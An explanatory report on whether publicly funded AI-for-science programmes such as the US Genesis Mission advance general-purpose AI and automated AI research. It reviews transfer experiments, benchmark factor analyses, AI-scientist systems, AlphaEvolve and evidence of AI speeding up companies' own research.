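# Do AI-for-science megaprojects advance general-purpose AI and automated AI research?

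## What these projects build, and what would count as spillover

An AI-for-science megaproject is a large, publicly led programme that builds or buys AI systems, data and computing for scientific research. The United States has the most prominent one, and governments in Europe and Asia have others. The programmes' stated goals include fusion power, new materials and new drugs. People who worry about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can attempt tasks in most fields, disagree about whether to welcome these programmes.

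Some see these projects as a way to get the benefits of AI without building general-purpose AI. An earlier version of this idea is "tool AI", a term that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Karnofsky agreed that autonomous, goal-seeking general AI was dangerous but thought there was no need to build it. His example, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains it, was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. A model that predicts how plasma behaves inside a fusion reactor looks like a tool in this sense, but it is much narrower than what Karnofsky had in mind, since "tool AI" usually refers to a general system.

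Others see the science programmes as another route to general agents. They think a system good enough to do science across many fields already has most of what a general agent needs, and that somebody could add goal-seeking with little effort by wrapping the model in a program that keeps prompting it for the next step. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order of 24 November 2025 that founded the American programme, gives this view some support. It begins with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" alongside the science.

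### The Genesis Mission

That order created the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy leads. The mission's goal is for American research and engineering to become twice as productive and influential within ten years, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It draws on the department's 17 national laboratories, which run much of the country's largest scientific equipment, and on roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. It is less clear how anyone would measure a doubling. *The Genesis Mission*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the definition of research output among the questions still to resolve.

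The mission combines the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, datasets, AI models, agents and robotic laboratories, with a list of problems to use it on. The order called for at least 20 problems, and in February 2026 the department named 26, including faster delivery of fusion energy, a better-run electricity grid, nuclear cleanup and digitising eight decades of nuclear research. In July the White House added a wider list for the whole government that includes childhood cancer and veterans' health. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from a think tank that broadly supports the effort, objects that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. It also notes that the challenges largely grew out of research the laboratories were already doing.

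The department chose its first 278 projects in July 2026. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of applications at more than 5,000. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. By October the first-year total had reached 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026). A first-phase team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that its method works. Second-phase awards are normally $6 million to $15 million over three years, and the October round gave 12 teams a total of $159 million.

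The Genesis Mission's budget is hard to determine. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing and model access. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommends at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

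Not all of this money is new, either. CSIS pointed out at the time that the original order relied on redeploying existing resources, and IFP traced most of the early awards to the department's regular budget. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to it. The source of the money matters a good deal for spillover, because relabelling existing funding changes less than adding new funding.

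Programmes elsewhere are smaller or less settled. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, and Britain's government backed an AI for Science Strategy with up to £137 million. China invests heavily in AI-driven research platforms, according to CSIS, which gives no total. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, involve much larger sums. The International Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asks for €35 billion over three years in its *CERN for AI*. But it criticises earlier versions of the idea because they "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia", and it wants a European institute that produces leading general-purpose models.

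### Four kinds of product

A narrow model handles one kind of scientific input and output. The best-known example is AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold takes the chain's sequence, compares it with related sequences from other organisms, and estimates the positions of its atoms, with a measure of confidence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It has since predicted the shapes of nearly every known protein. It cannot accept a request to summarise a paper or repair a computer program.

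Genesis includes narrow models such as MALA, which estimates how electrons arrange themselves in a material. Sandia National Laboratories developed it with the Center for Advanced Systems Understanding. The standard method, density functional theory, is limited in practice to a few hundred atoms. The Department of Energy reports MALA calculations with more than 100,000 atoms, and a speed-up of more than 5,000 times on systems of 2,000 atoms. MALA won an industry award in 2023, two years before Genesis existed, so the mission's contribution is distributing an existing model.

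Developers train a scientific foundation model on a large body of scientific data so that others can adapt it for many uses. These models vary in how general they are. Fusion-FM, one of the Genesis projects, is narrow because it covers only magnetic confinement fusion. Language-based models such as China's Intern-S1-Pro and Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT are broader and can read papers, equations and measurements from many disciplines. IFP expects many of the 26 challenges to need purpose-built models because off-the-shelf language models will not be enough. But the department's call for projects also includes a topic called "AI for Scientific Reasoning", and reasoning ability is hard to confine to one discipline.

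Agents pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Usually, a language model writes a plan, calls a tool such as a simulation or a laboratory robot, reads the output and chooses the next step, while supporting software passes messages, runs code and stores results. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory uses such a loop to recover valuable minerals from waste. The system proposes chemical conditions for separating a metal, then uses the experimental results to propose better ones. An agent system that carries out most or all of a research project, from idea to written result, is called an AI scientist. Sakana AI gave its system that name, and URSA, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, does similar work for Genesis.

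If the research project is about AI, the same kind of system does automated AI research, meaning the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. A Department of Energy chart of the teams that write shared model software for Genesis includes one named "AI Self Improvement". The name is weak evidence of what the team builds, but it is in tension with the hope that science programmes will avoid automated AI research.

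The last product is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train models (adjust them on data) and run them. The executive order calls for machines that can support large-scale model training as well as traditional simulation, and the department is adding new ones with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD. These machines can train models for any field, so one used for a plasma model could later be used for a language model.

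### A definition, and two test cases

Spillover is how much sooner an advance in general-purpose AI, or in automated AI research, arrives because of a science programme. If an advance arrives in March 2028 with the programme and would have arrived in September 2028 without it, the spillover is six months. If companies would have made the same advance by March anyway, the spillover is zero, however much work the programme's scientists put in. It could be negative if the programme hired people or bought chips that would otherwise have gone into general models. Nobody can observe when the advance would have arrived without the programme, so anyone who claims a spillover has to estimate that date from what other developers were doing at the time.

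Three other things are easy to mistake for spillover. The most common is two abilities improving at the same time. A new model often beats its predecessor at both chemistry and programming, but its developer probably used more compute and more data of every kind, and either could have raised both scores. To show that training on chemistry improved the programming, someone would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in their chemistry training data.

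Some science programmes use general AI that others built. Genesis project teams, for example, get agent software, computing time and advanced models from industry partners, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). This may be very good for the science, and it may be evidence of how useful general models have become, but it does not improve those models.

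A science result can also be useful to AI companies by accident. Cheap fusion power, for example, would benefit data centres, but it would benefit steelmakers too. Microelectronics is a harder case because helping AI is part of the plan. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes more efficient chips "for both AI computing and national security" as a goal. But a national laboratory's chip design causes spillover only when someone manufactures the chip and, because of it, trains or runs a better general model sooner.

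By this definition, the AlphaFold model is not spillover. It was a large advance in one part of biology, but it gave no language model a new ability. It used a technique from language research called attention, which was developed for machine translation and lets a network learn which parts of its input are relevant to which others. AlphaFold's fame may have brought DeepMind money and staff that then went into general models. That would count as spillover only if Google would have spent less on general AI without AlphaFold, and Google had plenty of other reasons to spend.

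When a laboratory rents a commercial language model to plan its experiments, its questions do not change the model, so the rental alone is not spillover. There could be spillover if the company trained its next model on records of the laboratory's work, including the scientists' corrections, or if the fees paid for research that the company could not otherwise afford. The first could happen through Genesis. Members of its consortium, about 70 organisations by November 2026, contribute resources such as computing power and technical expertise, and IFP reports that they gain access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure in return. Much of the answer therefore depends on whether their contracts allow them to train general models on that data.

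### Three routes, and what to compare them with

A science programme could advance general AI through skills, agents or shared resources. Each route needs its own comparison with what would have happened without the programme.

The route through skills depends on transfer, which means that training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it was not trained on. A model might learn from physics problems to keep track of long chains of reasoning, and then do better at law or programming. A fair test would train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the scientific material and once with something else in its place. Even a positive result would not show whether companies would have used similar material anyway. They all have access to textbooks, papers and mathematics problems, but not to decades of unpublished accelerator measurements.

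The worry about agents is that software that can run a chemistry project can also run a machine-learning project. The machine-learning project may even be easier, since many AI experiments run entirely on computers, without robots or reagents. Publicly funded agents should be compared with the agents that companies already had on the same date, because one that automates AI research a year after commercial agents could do so does not advance the field.

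Spillover through shared resources doesn't depend on a project's scientific content. When a government orders chips, pays for data centres or buys access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the suppliers end up with more capacity or money than they would have had. The baseline is what the suppliers would have built for their other customers. IFP puts industry's investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion. The Senate's draft figure for Genesis is less than 0.5% of that. The agencies' $5 billion would be about 5%, and only part of it buys computing.

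A small programme could still have a large effect if it supplied the one thing that developers lack. For Genesis to produce a big spillover, it would have to offer something that is both hard to get elsewhere and useful well outside its own science. But most of what the mission has that companies cannot easily buy is specialised, such as federal datasets, particle accelerators and nuclear records. Companies are already ahead in language models and agents, the parts of the mission closest to general-purpose AI.

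## Do scientific skills carry over into general ones?

Some AI developers think that any system good enough to do science will have to be general-purpose, whatever its builders set out to make. The argument goes like this:

1. Research draws on nearly every cognitive skill, including reading, mathematics, programming, planning and weighing evidence.
2. A system that is good at research therefore has those skills.
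3. Building that system therefore builds general AI.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute, holds a version of this view. *Intern-S1* (2025), its report on the scientific model of that name, describes research as one of the ultimate goals of artificial general intelligence. It argues that a research system must understand many unfamiliar kinds of data, such as molecular structures and seismic signals, and sustain long chains of reasoning while it tests a hypothesis or improves an experiment.

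Research needs all these skills, but a research group divides them among many people, and a science programme can divide them among many pieces of software. AlphaFold does only one job, and biologists find it very useful. So a programme could do a lot for science without building one system that has every skill.

A science AI programme that ends up with a general system may have started with one. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on top of Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that could already write text and code. The argument shows at most that science AI has to contain general AI, which is a much weaker claim than that science AI advances general AI.

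Others doubt that the most useful scientific models will be general. An essay in the AI newsletter Latent Space distinguishes "scientists", which reason in language, from "simulators", which predict how a physical system will behave. In the comments, its author argues that science needs both, and that simulators depend on data that takes years to generate and infrastructure that nobody has built yet. Better reasoning does little to shorten those delays. The author adds that the best models for protein folding, weather and materials came from outside OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them from specialised teams at DeepMind.

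*A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, similarly advises the Department of Energy to keep most scientific models separate and let a general model call them as tools. Scientific models often have assumptions about their field built into them, which a language model cannot easily absorb, and training everything together could make the combined model worse. The foundation makes an exception for mathematics and other symbolic fields, where reasoning is essential. Calling separate models as tools would produce little transfer, because it does not train the general model. But the foundation also wants the department to develop custom models with frontier companies, which could produce some transfer.

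### Models from public laboratories

In February 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a much larger successor to Intern-S1. The laboratory's technical report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), published in March, describes a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that uses about 22 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. The laboratory expanded Intern-S1, trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images, and produced about 270 billion tokens of captions for scientific figures. Intern-S1 had already received 5 trillion tokens of extra training, more than half of them scientific.

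The result is far ahead of two leading company models of the time on some science tests, and behind them in mathematics and programming.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Reasoning in many sciences | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
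| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Some of Intern-S1-Pro's lead on scientific tasks comes from training on related data. For example, it was trained on the dataset that accompanies Biology-Instruction, and the company models may not have been.

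None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the science data. Intern-S1-Pro scores higher than Intern-S1 on general tests (93.1 versus 86.0 on AIME, and 86.6 versus 83.5 on MMLU-Pro), but it is also four times the size, has a changed architecture, and was trained on several kinds of new data. The lab reports no results for a version trained without the science data.

The laboratory behind Intern-S1-Pro reports a case study in biology, but it concerns whether general ability helps with biology, not whether learning biology improves other skills. The laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data, although it had reworded the data for its own model. Intern-S1-Pro scored an average of 52.45, against 39.24 for the specialised model, and did better on 17 of 21 tasks. The laboratory attributes this to its model's size and stronger general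 reasoning, but did not separate the effects of the two.

The laboratory's engineers warn that mixing scientific and general data directly can cause "negative transfer", where learning one kind of material makes a model worse at another. To reduce this risk, they rewrote tables of measurements as ordinary sentences and put a different standing instruction before each kind of data to keep the two apart. They would have had less reason to take these steps if they had expected chemical formulas to improve a model at everything.

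Intern-S1-Pro may have helped general AI in a more mundane way, through engineering. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips run out of memory while others wait. The laboratory split the experts into one group per chip and had the router pick the best expert from each group, so every chip gets the same amount of work. The method isn't specific to science, and anyone training a large language model of this type can copy it. But many companies train such models and have their own ways of balancing the load, so the gain in time is probably very small.

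The American counterpart, Argonne's AuroraGPT, is much further from the frontier. By May 2025, Argonne had trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, according to slides from its computing facility, ALCF's *AuroraGPT* (2025). The data plan combined general text and code with scientific journals and government archives. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, an early press report, had described AuroraGPT as a one-trillion-parameter model. It also gives 1.7 trillion parameters as the reported size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model Argonne had trained is less than half a percent of that size.

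Training compute is a fairer basis for comparison than model size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, training AuroraGPT took about 8 × 10²² operations, and training Intern-S1-Pro on just its last 6 trillion tokens took more than nine times as many.

Argonne's ambitions are larger than this. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes an internally funded project to build a series of increasingly powerful models, aiming for one that can reason about science and generate new insights. The laboratory's supercomputer could also handle a larger model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that another team used it to run training for models of up to 220 billion parameters. But frontier companies are unlikely to learn much from a 7-billion-parameter model.

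Genesis could fund more work in this area. Its call for projects has 17 topics on particular scientific challenges and four on needs they share, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). The topic on AI for scientific reasoning seems most likely to produce skills that carry over. A first-phase award of $750,000 or less could pay for adapting an existing model, as several university groups have done, but a frontier model costs far more.

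### What happens when researchers train on science

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice with one science's tools helps in others. They collected 1,780 software tools from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, such as programs that compute the shape of a molecule. To make training examples, they chained tools together, ran the chain, and had a language model write a question that the result would answer. They then trained copies of a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on different sets of examples. The table gives the percentage of 259 tasks that each copy solved, counting a task as solved only if the copy got every part right.

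| Extra training | Physics | Chemistry | Life sciences | Materials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 7.1 | 23.4 |
| Physics tools | 30.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| Chemistry tools | 24.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Generic tools | 21.1 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 3.7 | 18.5 |

Training in one science helped the model in the others, while training with generic tools, such as web search and calendars, made it worse at all the sciences. The samples are small. There were only 37 materials tasks, so a gain of 10 percentage points there means about four more tasks solved, and the chemistry-trained model's gain in physics is about one more task solved out of 109.

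Shen and colleagues think the scientific examples taught habits like checking constraints and getting numbers exactly right, which would also be useful outside science. But every task in the test was scientific, so the results don't show whether the physics-trained model became better or worse at other tasks, such as booking a flight. And if skill with tools were a single general ability, practice with calendars should have helped with chemistry, unless the generic examples were worse in some other way.

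Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did check general skills. They showed models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and rewarded them for predicting which had more citations. The training set had about 720,000 pairs. On 1,000 new pairs, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, another Alibaba model, rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A separate copy trained only on computer science papers also improved by 6.5 points on physics and 3.4 on mathematics. Transfer from physics to computer science would be more relevant to automated AI research, but all of the single-field training used computer science papers.

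The fully trained model's general abilities barely changed. Its scores on five standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and factual accuracy changed by between -1.5 and +0.4 points, compared with 13 points on the task it had practised. The smaller Qwen3-4B's scores changed by at most 0.6 points. Some older models' scores changed more, but in both directions. For example, Llama 3.1-8B gained 7.2 points on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.6 on a graduate-level science test.

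This is better evidence about spillover than the Intern scores because it compares the same model before and after training, and it counts against large transfer. But it covers only a small part of science. Predicting citations is partly a matter of predicting what will be popular among researchers, and training on millions of derivations or laboratory records could have quite different effects.

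*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether science-specialised models are better at science than general-purpose ones. It compared 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images and X-ray patterns. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 54.9%, while the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

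That gap has several possible explanations. All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, so the comparison is between one developer's models and those of other developers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for scale, training or settings. They also work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models. Still, one of the four specialised models, Intern-S1-Pro, had scored about four times as high as GPT-5.2 on SciReasoner, so its scientific training does not seem to have carried over very far, even to other questions about science.

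### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all the others, which seems to be evidence that skills transfer. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago and named the common element *g*, for general intelligence.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis, one of the psychologists' methods, to language models. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five tests, one combination captured 90% of the variation. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

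On a set of four tests, the figure for models peaked at 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024. It then fell to 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, by which time developers had begun training models to reason at length. The drop may be due to chance, since the later group contains only four models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability number, using results from 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

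$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues call using a single number for capability a simplification, and some models do not fit it. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a programming test, while several scored lower than predicted on a test that uses images.

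Much of the common factor may simply reflect when models were released. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions and settings of recent models on 12 tests. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu also held out each test in turn and predicted its scores from the others. With the best-fitting statistical methods, several factors gave slightly better predictions than one, but another family of methods gave the opposite result.

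Scores on two skills can correlate strongly across models even if training on one skill doesn't improve the other. Suppose a model's chemistry score depends only on how much chemistry data it was trained on, and its programming score depends only on how much code. Each unit of data adds 20 points to the matching score. A company adds one unit of each every year, and in 2026 it also trains an extra version with more chemistry data. Both scores rise by 20 points a year, so they correlate perfectly across the yearly models. The extra version scores higher in chemistry than the standard 2026 model, but the same in programming.

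| Model | Chemistry data | Code | Chemistry score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 2025 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 2026 | 3 | 3 | 70 | 80 |
| 2026, extra chemistry | 4 | 3 | 90 | 80 |

The two scores rise together perfectly across the yearly models, so a single factor explains all the variation between them, even though the extra chemistry doesn't improve programming. The factor found in real models could arise in the same way or because skills transfer, and the correlations would look the same in both cases.

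### General models doing specialist work

General-purpose models can do more specialist work when they can use specialised software. Shen and colleagues also tested existing models from AI companies on their tasks, with and without the scientific tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the tasks by reasoning alone and 41.3% with the tools, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went from 22.4% to 35.9%. Long tasks remained hard even with the tools, and GPT-5 solved only 34.6% of those that took eight or more steps, compared with 58.8% of those that took up to three.

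This gives some support to the view that science requires general intelligence. But it is a case of general AI advancing science, which is the opposite of spillover from science to general AI. A public programme also has less reason to build its own general scientific model if it can connect a company's model to specialised ones. The programme would then mostly contribute data and narrow models, and there is little sign so far that these make general models more capable.

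## Can a system that automates science also automate AI research?

A science programme could speed up AI research without teaching any model new skills, because it pays people to build agents. Someone worried about this might reason as follows:

1. Researchers in most fields do the same things: they read, propose an idea, test it, interpret the result and write it up.
2. Software that takes a language model through those steps in chemistry can also do so in machine learning.
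3. Some machine-learning research leads to better AI.
4. So a government that pays for science agents also pays for automated AI research.

The premises are mostly sound, but they leave out timing, and spillover depends on whether companies already had agents as good.

### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, worked with academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia to build the best-known AI scientist. The team's August 2024 preprint presented it as a step towards fully automated scientific discovery, at a cost of about $15 a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described a later version.

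The user names a subfield of machine learning. The system proposes ideas, each with a rationale and an experiment plan, then searches a database of papers and drops any that are too close to existing work.

Next the system writes and runs the code. In the 2024 version, people gave it a working program to modify, but the later version can also start without one. It tries many variants, keeps the best, adjusts the settings, runs the planned experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter.

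It keeps notes as it goes and uses them to fill in a blank conference paper template section by section, adding plots and citations. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

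The workshop's bar was fairly low, with 70% of submissions accepted, against 32% for the main conference. If three ordinary papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would get in about one time in five, so the result is consistent with the papers being of ordinary workshop quality or somewhat worse. People also selected the most promising ideas, code and manuscripts at each stage, though they did not edit them. The team's researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

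Lu and colleagues also ran the system with language models ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and newer models produced better papers. The underlying model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The scores came from the automated reviewer, which is lenient. It would have accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But leniency alone would not produce an upward trend. Much of the AI Scientist's improvement seems to have come from general models that companies were building anyway, so here too general AI helped the science system.

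### Why machine learning comes first

Lu and colleagues describe their system as automating "the entire scientific process end to end", but every paper it wrote was about machine learning. They chose that field because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer. They suggest the same method could work in chemistry once automated laboratories can run the experiments.

*AutoResearch AI* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed systems across the sciences and found that automation has gone furthest where a computer can run the work and check it quickly. Laboratory biology, medicine and chemistry lag behind. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas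 of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, they could only propose experiments. Checking the output became the bottleneck, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months.

A simple formula shows why the same agent speeds up some fields more than others. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that an agent can take over, and *k* how many times faster than a person the agent does that share. Then

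$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would shorten a ten-month project to 5.5 months if it could do half of the work, because five months of work would shrink to half a month and the other five would stay the same. If it could do only a fifth of the work, the project would still take 8.2 months. These numbers are illustrative.

| Share the agent can do (*p*) | Speed-up if the agent is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the agent is instant |
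|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |

A faster agent makes little difference when most of the time is spent growing cells or waiting for a furnace. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues similarly that if half of an AI company's work is not coding and can't be sped up, faster coding can at most double the company's output.

This also limits what a science programme adds. A robotic laboratory raises *p* in chemistry because the agent can then run experiments as well as plan them. It doesn't raise *p* in AI research, which doesn't need physical laboratory experiments. AI researchers therefore need robotic laboratories less than any other part of an AI-for-science programme, although companies are least likely to build that part themselves.

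### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest case of a discovery system improving its maker's AI. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Google's language model, Gemini, proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, keeps the best ones and some others for variety, and gives them to Gemini as the starting point for the next round.

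DeepMind's 2025 white paper on AlphaEvolve reports results in mathematics and in Google's own engineering. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made one kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Later in 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). It matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several.

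AlphaEvolve therefore supports the second premise fairly well, since the same system worked on pure mathematics and on AI training without anyone rebuilding it. The effect on AI was small, though, as a 100-day training run would finish only one day sooner.

It also depended on the system being at Google, which had the training code, an automatic way to time it and a model about to be trained. A national laboratory with an identical system could speed up its own software and publish the result, and AI companies could copy any part that suited their chips. But those companies already have engineers and agents working on the same kernels.

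### Does an agent's experience carry over?

An agent that had run hundreds of fusion or chemistry projects might pick up general research habits that helped it do better on AI projects. This would differ from transfer within a model, because the agent's experience would be stored in notes, files and old code while the model itself stayed the same.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a modest version of this idea. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, and allowed 30 minutes for most tasks. One copy of each agent kept its history and files from task to task, while another started each task afresh.

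Experience helped the agents start faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. Most of this lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points. The other four agents' scores changed by between -0.9 and +0.4 points.

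Qin and colleagues also tried giving fresh agents written notes from earlier tasks. Notes from related tasks did not reliably improve final results more than notes from unrelated tasks, and some very specific notes kept an agent using a weaker method.

These tasks were short, and most comparisons used a single pair of runs, so results might differ for longer projects. But the tasks in each series were much more alike than plasma physics and language-model training are, so experience is unlikely to carry over better between those two fields.

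### Agents in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis team with "AI Self Improvement" in its name does more modest work than the name suggests. *What is ModCon?* (2026), a Department of Energy slide deck, describes the team's software, APEIRON, as a way to keep specialised models up to date. For example, if operators replace a magnet in an X-ray source, a model's predictions of the source's pulse strength can drift from the measurements. APEIRON detects the drift, triggers further training on the new data and continues to monitor the result.

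After retraining, the model may be only as accurate as it was before the magnet changed. People who worry about self-improving AI have in mind a system that designs a better AI system, which can then design an even better one. APEIRON's listed functions do not include designing new kinds of model. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*, the web page of the consortium that writes this shared software, advertises "self-improving AI models" without distinguishing retraining from designing better AI systems, which probably makes the work sound more dramatic than it is. Companies have long retrained models when their data changed, so APEIRON adds little to what they can do.

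The Common Agentic Framework is closer to general AI because nothing about it is specific to science. It lets a researcher start agents on a laptop and run them across several laboratories' supercomputers, with thousands of models, agents and tools working at once. In one demonstration, it processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes with Meta's open model Llama 3.3. An AI researcher could use the framework to run machine-learning experiments.

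Companies can already do this too. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to produce its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Genesis's own data-preparation toolkit runs on commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The framework's main contribution is to connect machines and datasets that belong to different laboratories. This matters a lot to a physicist but very little to an AI company with its own data centres.

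The records these agents leave may be more valuable to a company than the software. A working meeting on Genesis agents recommended that every serious run leave a record of its plans, tool calls and errors, and of each time a scientist approved, corrected or stopped the agent, according to slides in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*. So far this is only a recommendation. Such records could be good training data for a general research agent, if the contracts allow it, because few companies can get thousands of corrections from working nuclear engineers and accelerator physicists.

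### How far companies have automated their own research

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

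The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check this evidence, but the redaction suggests that Anthropic thinks its methods are well ahead of what others know.

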